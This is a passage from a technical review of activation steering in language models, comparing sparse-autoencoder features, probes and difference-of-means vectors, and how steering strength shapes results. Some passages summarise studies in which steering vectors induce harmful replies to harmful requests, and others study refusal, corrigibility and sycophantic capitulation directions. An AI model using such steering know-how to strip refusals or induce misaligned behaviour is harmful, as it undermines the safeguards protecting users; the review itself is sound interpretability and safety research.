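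Few features in Gemma 2 have both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third show the reverse. One feature from layer 8 of the 2B model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering with it does nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength the model writes "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature from layer 22 that makes the word "hair" more likely has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair.

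Selecting features by output score therefore helps, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement the paper reports. For that figure, the paper compares the filtered features with the result Wu and colleagues published in AxBench. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another. The output score also suits concepts with a characteristic vocabulary. Refusals have one because they tend to begin with an apology, but no list of 20 tokens captures agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

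*Look Before You Steer* uses a broader test that doesn't depend on particular words and discards features that barely change next-token probabilities. Even so, in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 percent of the features tested at layer 20 did not respond at the largest coefficient, compared with 46 percent at layer 36. This seems at odds with Arad and colleagues' finding that late layers contain the best features for steering. Steering strength may explain part of the difference, because Arad and colleagues scaled each push to the largest feature activity in the prompt.

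### How a difference of means breaks down into features

An SAE's features have an exact relationship to the difference of means. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error ε. Averaging over the positive and negative examples and subtracting gives

Δ = Σᵢ (z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻) eᵢ + (ε̄⁺ − ε̄⁻).

The difference of means is a weighted sum of the SAE's decoder directions, plus the difference in average reconstruction error between the two sets of examples. Each weight is the difference in a feature's average activation between the two sets, and it can be negative.

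A single feature can therefore have a low cosine with Δ and still be part of it. If ten perpendicular features contribute equally and the error is negligible, each has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the sum. With 50 features, the cosine falls to 0.14. We cannot tell from these low cosines which of the features affect the behavior.

Passing Δ itself through the encoder does not give the right weights. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why, using a contrastive vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The vector was much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, so the encoder's biases outweighed the dot products. The most active feature had a value of 95.0, compared with 89.1 when the input was a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same for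 both inputs.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain components that are present whatever the text. These components are strongly negative on average along the encoder direction of that top feature, and the encoder has learned a bias of about +86 to cancel them. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared components but not the bias, and rescaling the difference can't restore them.

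The encoder also cannot output negative numbers. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative side, so their weights in Δ are negative. The encoder outputs zero for these features and can also wrongly show others as active. For example, one feature was active mainly on the negative prompts, and a second, with a cosine of −0.82 to the first, was rarely active on either side. Subtracting the first is almost the same as adding the second, so the encoder showed the second as active.

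Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results to get the weights in the formula above. This keeps the inputs similar to those the SAE was trained on and allows negative weights, but the errors of the two reconstructions can add up.

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) applied gradient pursuit to SAEs. This method keeps the dictionary but discards the encoder, so the encoder's bias can't distort the result. It builds a weighted sum by repeatedly adding the dictionary entry that best matches the part of the vector not yet accounted for and readjusting the weights, until it has used a set number of entries. Negative weights are still a problem. If the method forbids them, it can make the same substitution as the encoder. If it allows them, and two features have a cosine of −0.82, the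 same vector can be described in two nearly equivalent ways.

The same update from Google DeepMind shows how much negative weights can matter. The team built a steering vector in GPT-2 XL from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" minus its negation. Keeping only the features with an obvious meaning on the positive sentence made the vector much worse. Adding the three to five strongest features from the negative sentence drastically improved this reduced vector, although those features seemed to concern the word "constantly". Removing two features for blank spaces from the original vector also improved it, so the contrast had included something irrelevant. For anger, a single feature steered better than the full contrast between "Anger" and "Calm" and did less damage to the model's predictions.

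Chalnev and colleagues use the dictionary to measure effects. They steer the model with a vector, let it write, pass the text back through the model and record how much each feature's average activity has changed. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear map from a vector x to the changes it causes:

ŷ = xM + b.

According to the fit, column j of M is the direction that raises feature j in the text most efficiently. The steering vector is this column scaled to length 1, minus a correction for features that tend to rise no matter which vector is used.

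Each method's score on nine topics in Gemma 2 2B was a rating for the topic multiplied by a rating for coherence, at the method's best strength. The targeted vectors averaged 0.36, contrastive vectors 0.22 and plain decoder directions 0.13. For London, the scores were 0.54, 0.05 and 0.01, in the same order. The contrastive vector beat the targeted one by small margins for Christianity and conspiracies, and sometimes beat it in the larger 9B model. The tests covered only topics, in a model without chat training, so the results may not carry over to refusal or honesty. They show that a decoder direction can steer poorly towards a concept that the dictionary contains, because the direction that best reconstructs a feature need not be the one that best produces it in text.

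### Single features against the difference of means

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the difference of means with single dictionary features on formatting instructions in Gemma 2 9B and on mathematics in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To find candidate features, Xie listed the most active features at the last token of the prompt, with and without the instruction or worked examples, and kept those that appeared only when the instruction or examples were present. Xie then tested mathematics without worked examples and counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output.

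| Task | Difference of means | Best single feature | Text in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% (the word "JSON") |
| All lowercase | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% (the instruction) |
| All uppercase | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% (the instruction) |
| GSM8K mathematics, 2B | 13.0% | 18.9% | 18.4% ("Since") |
| GSM8K mathematics, 9B | 58.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% ("First") |
| SVAMP mathematics, 9B | 56.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% ("to") |

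The large gap on JSON fits the idea that a format involves several features. Three features with JSON in their labels reached 43.9, 25.6 and 0 percent when used alone. For lowercase, two features worked nearly as well as the difference of means, although their labels were about audio and punctuation. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 80 to 90 prompts, so the lowercase gap amounts to three or four prompts in a single run.

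The advantage for features on mathematics is less impressive than it looks. Both kinds of steering made the model begin its answer with a particular word, and putting that word in the prompt worked about as well. On GSM8K in the 2B model, the comparison was in effect between answers beginning with "Since" and answers beginning with "If". On SVAMP, much of the feature's lead in the 9B model comes from the difference of means lowering the score below the unsteered model's 64.7 percent.

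Xie found no feature for steering the model to include a given word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction. A difference of means can still produce this behavior to some extent. Small changes across many features could add up to a usable vector even if no single feature changes enough to be selected.

### Bundles of features and denoised directions

Joad and colleagues' refusal direction averages only ten features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested sets of 100 to 1,500. They ranked features with four statistical scores and steered towards using facts from the prompt over memorized ones, towards positive sentiment and away from toxic text. Steering success rose quickly as they added features, then leveled off or fell. The ranking didn't identify the best set of 100 features,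 since some sets that combined the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from the next 100 did better than the top 100.

They also trained linear probes on the same activations and measured each feature's cosine with the probe direction. The cosine fell roughly exponentially with rank, but a few low-ranked features also had high cosines. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity to the probe goes with steering effectiveness. But they did not steer with each feature separately, so the link rests on the assumption that high-ranked features steer well. Their own success rates give another reason for doubt:

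| Steering direction | Prompt facts | Sentiment | Non-toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: none | 41.1% | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B: difference of means | 60.3% | 42.5% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B: probe | 42.4% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B: feature bundles | 58.5–59.8% | 44.4–50.0% | 71.3–73.8% |
| Llama 2 7B: none | 38.1% | 38.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B: difference of means | 63.6% | 45.0% | 67.9% |
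| Llama 2 7B: probe | 65.4% | 47.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 7B: feature bundles | 68.5–70.0% | 45.1–65.6% | 72.3–80.8% |

In Gemma, steering with the probe barely changed the model's use of facts from the prompt or the toxicity of its text, while the bundles improved both. Since steering along the probe direction itself had so little effect, a feature's cosine similarity with that direction is unlikely to explain why the feature steers. The bundles mostly outperformed the difference of means, though Liu and colleagues chose each bundle's size by its steering performance.

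Their proposed improvement adds to each top-ranked feature the features whose decoder directions are most similar to it. This is meant to address feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features, some of which then get low scores. The additions raised success by up to 4.5 percentage points, but usually by less than 2.5. Features with similar directions can have unrelated meanings. For example, the closest neighbors of a feature for differing perspectives in relationships included one for programming errors.

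Zhao and colleagues use features to clean up the other two kinds of direction. They multiply the activity of the most discriminative features by a factor m between 10 and 100, leave the other features unchanged, rebuild the activations, and compute a difference of means or train a probe on the result. In the formula for Δ, this multiplies only the selected features' terms by m. Setting m = 1 gives the ordinary difference of means, a very large m gives a bundle of the selected features, and values in between give a mix of the two. For a penalized probe, amplifying the features increases their variance, so the penalty discourages their use less.

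In Llama 3.1 8B, denoising raised success rates across six concepts by 4 to 14 percentage points for probes and 2 to 16 for differences of means. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced no gain or a slight loss in five of the twelve comparisons. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a six-point difference amounts to three prompts, and the denoised vectors in Llama could be tuned over up to 35 combinations of settings. Zhao and colleagues did not report how much denoising changed the vectors' directions, so it is unknown whether it brings probes and differences of means closer together.

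Subtracting a bundle of features can also have effects that subtracting any one of them doesn't. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three nearly perpendicular features for philosophical and introspective text in Qwen. Subtracting one at a time left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally and none of 360 for other sets of three features. The model can apparently compensate for the loss of one feature but not always for the loss of all three, so a feature may play a role even if removing it alone has no effect.

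### Whether the same features recur

A refusal feature found by one SAE may not appear in another, even if both are trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, 30 percent of features were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared, and with nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

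Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a feature can be interpretable and still not appear in another dictionary. The proportion of shared features fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a penalty on total activity than for those that keep a fixed number of active features.

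Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between runs. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. But they used a smaller dictionary of 16,384 entries and compared only the decoder directions, which makes a match easier. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and responded more often to fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions far less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. A feature that strongly affects a common behavior is therefore more likely than average to recur, though a cosine of 0.7 still allows two versions of it to be 46 degrees apart.

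The unstable features of one run also lie largely in the same subspace as those of another. For example, one SAE might have entries along three perpendicular axes, while another has an entry pointing equally along all three. The cosine between that entry and each of the first SAE's entries is 0.58, so none of them match, although the first SAE can express the second's entry exactly. A difference of means in that space would be the same vector for both SAEs, and only its breakdown into features would differ. But the measured subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60 percent of the residual stream's, so sharing it is weak evidence that two SAEs represent a particular behavior in the same way.

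The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary as well as the seed. A small SAE may have one general feature where a larger one has several specific ones, and a specific feature can replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another feature covers that word. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAE features are not basic units of a model, since they change with dictionary size. *Aligned Training* (2026) shows that changes in training can reduce the dependence on the seed for dictionaries of 65,000 entries in Gemma 2 2B, but a more repeatable dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the directions the model uses.

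Instability of this kind is easy to miss in Gemma 2, the model used in most of these steering experiments. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the standard public collection for that model, started from the same random seed. Agreement between its dictionaries may therefore partly reflect the shared seed. Xie, Liu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all used published dictionaries and did not retrain them from other seeds, so it is unclear how much of the gap between a feature and a difference of means, such as the gap on JSON, would remain with a different seed.

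## How steering strength changes the comparison

Any behavioral gap measured between a dictionary feature and a difference of means also depends on how strongly researchers apply each vector, because the direction that steers better at one strength can steer worse at another.

### Measuring strength relative to the activations

The coefficient α means little on its own because it multiplies vectors of very different lengths. A decoder direction usually has length 1. A difference of means has its own length, which depends partly on how consistently the examples differ. Suppose N pairs of examples give N differences, all of length ℓ, with an average cosine of c between them. Their mean then has length

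ℓ√(c + (1 − c)/N).

With 250 pairs, this is 0.71ℓ if c is 0.5 but only 0.23ℓ if c is 0.05, so α = 1 gives a push about three times as strong for the more consistent behavior.

Because activation lengths also vary between layers and models, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines a relative strength η, which divides the length of the added vector by the average length r of the unsteered activations at that layer:

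η = ‖αv‖ / r.

For example, suppose a layer's activations have an average length of 60, the difference of means has length 12, and the decoder direction has length 1. With α = 2, the relative strength is 24/60, or 0.4, for the difference of means and 2/60, or about 0.03, for the decoder direction. The decoder direction would need α = 24 to match. In another model, with activations of average length 600, α = 24 would give a decoder direction of length 1 a relative strength of only 0.04.

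The same relative strength can have different effects at different layers, since some layers are more sensitive. Raj steered four models towards each of seven behaviors at η = 0.2 and measured how much the other six behaviors changed. The average change in probability was about 0.036 when Raj steered 42 percent of the way through the layers, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested. Relative strength is therefore most useful for comparing directions at the same layer.

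*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a different unit, scaling a probe direction so that strength 1 equals the gap between the two groups' averages along it. A difference of means needs no such rescaling, because adding it once moves the negative average exactly onto the positive one. Sadeghi and Becker instead equalized how much each vector disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text. Raj used this method for a control and found that random vectors causing the same disturbance had almost no effect on the target behavior.

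### When the effect is proportional to strength

For a sufficiently small push, calculus gives the effect of steering. Let f be some output of the model, such as the score of a word that begins a refusal, and treat it as a function of the activation h. The matrix J lists how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of h. Then

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ αJv.

If the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of the first coordinate and falls by 0.1 for each unit of the second, J is (0.3, −0.1). For v = (2, 1), Jv is 0.5, so α = 2 should raise the score by about 1.

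As long as this first-order approximation holds for two directions of equal length, the one with the larger Jv has the larger effect at every positive strength. If their ranking on a given prompt changes as the strength rises, the approximation must have failed for at least one of them.

The first-order approximation fails partly because it omits the next term in the expansion, ½α²vᵀHv, where H contains the second derivatives of f. This term grows with the square of the strength, so if it is a tenth as large as the first-order term at some strength, the two are equal at ten times that strength. The approximation also fails because probabilities level off near 0 and 1, even while the underlying scores keep changing.

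Normalization sets another limit. In most current language models, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If v is perpendicular to h, the original activation then keeps only 1/√(1 + η²) of its size, while the steering component has a size of η/√(1 + η²) relative to the standard length:

| Relative strength η | Original activation | Steering component |
|---|---|---|
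| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Beyond a relative strength of about 1, more steering adds little to the steering component but continues to shrink everything else in the activation, including information about the prompt. In the limit, the next layer receives the same input whatever the user asked. This plausibly explains why the output of strongly steered models stops making sense, though the experiments below don't separate this effect from other possible causes.

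### Measured dose-response curves

Bas and Novak reported that trait scores rose and then fell as steering got stronger. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with differences of means for 50 behaviors, using coefficients from 1 to 20. Most trait scores fell over much of that range, but a few behaviors, mainly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

The ranking of behaviors also changed between two of Bas and Novak's analyses. In the coefficient sweep, personas such as a pirate reached higher peaks than personality traits such as extraversion. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 and personas 67.1. Bas and Novak don't explain the discrepancy, but a different choice of coefficients could produce it.

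The best strength can also depend on how many examples the vector was computed from. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones. If a difference of means from one paper and a probe from another perform differently at the same strength, the cause may therefore be dataset size rather than the method.

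Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, show that the falling half of a curve can be misleading. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and subtracted the original model's average activations from the copy's on the same prompts. They added the resulting vectors to the original model at layers 0 to 15 and gave it 313 harmful requests. The number of coherent, harmful replies rose from 1 at strength 1 to 27 at strength 2 and 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and 0 at strength 5.

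That fall came from a loss of coherence, not a return to safe behavior. All 313 replies passed the coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. Of the 63 coherent replies at strength 3, 40 were harmful, so the vector still had its intended effect when the model could write coherently. Counting only harmful replies would make strengths 1 and 5 look almost equally safe, although the model worked normally at strength 1 and produced almost entirely broken text at strength 5.

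### Prompts on which steering has the reverse effect

An average curve can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In the first-order approximation, J depends on the activation, and therefore on the prompt. If Jv is positive for most prompts but negative for a few, the same vector shifts the behavior the wrong way on those few, and a larger coefficient shifts it further, at least while the approximation holds.

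Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict such reversals. For each of 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun used contrastive activation addition to build a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then tested it on 500 other prompts. Reversals were less common where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. In the least steerable sets, many of these differences were scattered or nearly perpendicular to the vector, so the vector, which is their average, represented few of them.

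Reversals were also less common where the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation as the distance between their averages relative to their scatter. Inconsistent differences also shorten the mean, as the formula above shows. A shorter vector could by itself seem weak at a fixed coefficient, but it cannot explain a reversal.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the separation of positive and negative examples and steering success. This may be compatible with Braun's result, because Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the scatter, and they scored written answers instead of two-choice questions. Braun's evidence is correlational and comes from a single model released in 2023. Still, it is a reason to compare directions prompt by prompt, since two vectors with the same average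 effect could backfire on different prompts.

### Comparing two directions fairly

An invented example shows how the chosen strength can determine which direction performs better. As strength increases, direction A takes effect quickly and soon disrupts the text, while direction B takes effect more gradually. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Relative strength | A: trait | A: coherence | B: trait | B: coherence |
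|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95 | 20 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 93 | 30 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 85 | 45 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 60 | 62 | 86 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 25 | 75 | 78 |

At a relative strength of 0.2, A leads B by 65 to 45, but at 0.4, B leads A by 75 to 30. A researcher who tested only one strength could accurately report a lead for either A or B, depending on the strength chosen.

Comparing the whole curves avoids this problem and also shows whether the chosen strength is too high to tell the vectors apart. Two refusal vectors will seem identical if the model refuses nearly everything under both, even if one reaches that point at half the strength of the other.

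We can also compare the directions at equal coherence. If we interpolate between the rows above, A scores 45 and B scores 37.5 at a coherence of 93. At a coherence of 78, A scores about 62 and B scores 75. Matching on coherence is fairer than matching on strength, but the ranking still depends on how much coherence we are willing to lose.

The same thing happens with real vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, searched for the coefficients that bring each method close to a target coherence and interpolated between them. They used two targets: a coherence of 80, and the average coherence of the model's replies when an instruction in the prompt asks for the trait. The second was the stricter target, and every steering vector in the table scored lower there. These are the scores in Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior:

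| Steering vector | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained to make the desired replies likely | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Trained to reproduce the activations under prompting | 71.6 | 48.8 |

The difference of means has the highest score at a coherence of 80 and by far the lowest at the stricter level. However, Heyman and Vandeputte added it only at the reply's tokens, while they added the trained vectors at the question's tokens too. The choice of tokens can matter a great deal. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, a malicious prompt reduced the model's honesty score to 24 out of 100. Adding an honesty vector at every token raised the score to 75, while adding the same vector with the same coefficient only at the reply's tokens raised it to 38. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this choice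 made no substantial difference in their tests, so it probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

The two trained vectors, which act at the same positions, also swap ranks, though the gaps are small, at 2 to 3 points. In the two Llama models that Heyman and Vandeputte tested, both trained vectors beat the difference of means at both levels of coherence. A ranking can therefore be stable, but confirming that requires testing more than one level.

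Matching on coherence also misses damage that doesn't reduce fluency. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept coherence at or above 90 percent of its level under an honest or compassionate prompt. Constant addition at these settings still lowered the model's scores on all three of their capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Raj's procedure sets a limit on lost capability instead. It has four steps:

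1. Build the vector from one set of questions, and use a second set to choose the layer at which it changes the behavior most.
2. At that layer, try nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning).
3. Keep the coefficient with the largest effect on the behavior among those that meet the budget. The budget is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy must stay within it on every benchmark. If nothing useful qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
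4. Freeze these choices and test both the behavior and the benchmarks on new questions, without any further tuning.

Four models, seven behaviors and two directions of steering gave 56 cases. With the 1-point capability budget, the procedure applied steering in only 24 of them. The effect on behavior persisted on new questions in 23 of those, but the model stayed within the budget in only 9, a joint success rate of 37.5 percent. The rate rose to 72.7 percent (40 of 55 cases) at 3 points and 76.8 percent (43 of 56) at 5 points. The average effect on behavior hardly changed between the tuning questions and the new ones, so the main risk was that a setting would harm capability more than it seemed to during tuning.

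The figure at 1 point is low partly because the test is strict, as Raj acknowledges. If steering corrected 3 percent of the answers to 1,500 questions and made another 3 percent wrong, accuracy would stay the same. But the lower confidence bound on the change would still be more than 1 point below zero, so the steering would fail.

A budget can also miss losses on tasks it doesn't cover. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was outside the budget, fell by 10 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The effects also didn't always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free-form replies. Steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, from an average of 2.29 on a four-point scale to 2.77 or 1.35. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to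 2.51.

All of Raj's vectors are differences of means, so these results don't rank the different kinds of direction. A ranking would require running the procedure separately for each kind, with the same budget and number of settings to try. Tuning one method over 35 combinations and another over five would favor the first even if the directions were equally good.

### Evidence across model sizes

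Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested how capitulation changes with size in eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Capitulation here is a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

Each model answered trivia questions, received one of four kinds of objection, such as doubt or an appeal to an expert, and answered again. For each question on which the model gave in to some objections and resisted others, Aamir and Bin Adil subtracted the average activation before it resisted from the average before it gave in. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction, then tested how well it predicted whether the model would give in on held-out questions. Their measure, AUROC, is the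 probability that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of resisting, so 0.5 is chance. Before collecting any data, they set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction.

In three models, they also ablated the direction at every layer and counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Change in switches after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
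|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Only the three largest of the eight models passed the threshold, but the score didn't rise steadily with size. The 14B model scored lower than the 7B model, possibly because it gave in least often, which left fewer questions to learn from. The Llama results are also not independent, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down the 8B model and training them on the outputs of larger models.

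Ablation had a clear effect only in Qwen 7B, where switches fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction works as a probe predicts whether removing it changes behavior. This is reasonable, but three models are weak evidence for it. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so ablation could have as large an effect there as in Qwen 7B. The result for Llama 8B rules out a drop of that size, but the ablation software made this model repeat itself in 13 percent of replies, with or without the ablation. The 14B model, with an AUROC of 0.720, would be the natural next test, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it because of the cost.

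The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so every comparison between giving in and resisting also compared two kinds of objection. In a later check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen 7B, these directions had cosines of 0.10 to 0.50 with one another, which suggests that they share a component but are not all the same direction.

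Ablating a direction does not require choosing a steering strength. But Aamir and Bin Adil did not test adding directions, so a direction with no clear effect when removed might still cause capitulation when added.

Herbster and colleagues compared probes with differences of means in two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen for honesty, and 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion. These values are far above the 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker found near the probe end of their family, but model size may not be the reason. Herbster and colleagues trained their honesty probes with a penalty, used only 50 pairs of responses, and averaged the activations over each response, so the probes may have stayed close to the difference of means. They attribute Qwen's lower value for honesty to greater overlap between the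 honest and dishonest activations.

They steered only with the probe directions, so the high cosine similarities don't establish that a difference of means would have had the same effect at the same strength. At 70 billion parameters, small changes in layer or coefficient still sharply reduced performance with constant addition, and compassion steering at a coefficient of 4 or more lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Steering only the tokens on the wrong side of the probe's decision boundary worked over a wider range of settings.

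## Why different directions can have the same effect

Herbster and colleagues' probes for compassion had cosines of 0.98 or more with the difference of means, so similar steering effects would be unsurprising. Vectors with cosines of 0.3 or less can also steer alike, which is harder to explain. There are several possible reasons, and all could hold at once. The parts in which the vectors differ may have little effect on the model's behavior, or each vector may have a small component along the same effective direction. Later layers may also turn the effects of different steering vectors into the same computation.

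### Parts of a vector that the model may ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behavior can't tell us which of many steering vectors is the real one. Their argument has four steps:

1. For a small push, adding αv changes the scores of the possible next tokens by about αJv, where J now has one row for each token in the vocabulary.
2. J has a null space, meaning that there are directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0.
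3. Adding such a direction to v makes no difference, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.
4. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect as v.

Suppose the output depends only on the first of three coordinates. Then (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.04.

The algebra is sound as long as the first-order approximation holds, so the argument depends on how large the null space is. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large one because they think a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways. They report effective ranks of 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model, which would mean that most directions have no effect. But they estimated these ranks from the activations of 200 prompts,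 not from J. This measures how many dimensions the activations vary in, which may differ from the number the later layers respond to. With one activation per prompt, the estimate could not exceed 200.

J also changes with the prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs on every prompt. In their proof, they choose a v₀ that has no effect for one J and then treat it as having no effect for every J. They therefore assume a shared null space without showing that one exists.

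A direction can be null for one prompt but not for another. At the last layer, most current models rescale a prompt's final activation h to a standard length before scoring tokens, so making h longer doesn't change the output. This makes h a null direction for that prompt, but adding it to a different prompt's final activation generally does change the output.

Different prompts can have large null spaces that share no direction. Suppose the stream has 4,000 dimensions and the output responds to only 400 of them on any one prompt. Each prompt then has a null space of 3,600 dimensions. But if the output responds to a different 400 on each of ten prompts, with no overlap, those sets cover all 4,000 dimensions and no direction is inert for all ten prompts.

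Direct measurements support the weaker claim that models respond much more to some directions than to others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how pushes at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B change the final activation. The sensitivity had an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole model. In OLMo, another language model, the whole-model figure fell from about 326 before training to about 42 late in training, so training concentrates the sensitivity in fewer directions.

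The model may respond to many more directions than an effective rank of 6.7 suggests. Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared gain. For example, one direction with a gain of 10 and a thousand with gains of 0.1 give an effective rank of about 2.5, although the model responds to all 1,001. A large enough push along the weak directions would have an effect.

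*Shaped SAEs* (2026) averages J over many inputs and also finds that a few directions account for most of the downstream effect. But opposite signs cancel in an average, so a direction that raises a token's score on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half would appear to have no effect.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a measure that avoids this problem by averaging JᵀJ, whose terms cannot cancel. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate an effective rank of 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions, which would leave little room for a shared null space. But the estimate is very uncertain. They extrapolated it from how the number of SAE features that affect the output grows with dictionary size, and its 95 percent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, an upper bound more than twice the number of dimensions. We therefore don't know whether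 there is a shared null space or how large it is.

We can also test whether the differences between vectors are inert. Two vectors that change a concept equally and differ only in inert parts should disturb all other predictions equally. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derived the push that achieves a given change with the least disturbance, and compared it with other methods on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". At the same change in verb form, contrastive activation addition disturbed the predictions for unrelated tokens more than the derived push did, by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama 3 8B and 1.8 in Qwen3 8B. The contrastive vectors therefore tended to contain parts that had little to do with the verb form but still affected the model. In about three cases out of ten, however, the contrastive vector caused less disturbance.

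Inert parts could in principle account even for the cosine of −0.54 that Venkatesh and Kurapath found between two vectors with similar effects. Suppose two vectors of length 1 share an effective part with squared length s, and the rest of each is inert. The inert parts can at most point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine is at least

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

If the cosine is −0.54, then s can be at most 0.23, so at least 77 percent of each vector's squared length would have to be inert. A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect on the measured trait.

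An earlier version of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives some reason to think that different directions can have the same effect. It compares difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness and humor with copies that include a random perpendicular component. In the main test, the scores under the original and perturbed vectors differed by less than 0.16 standard deviations.

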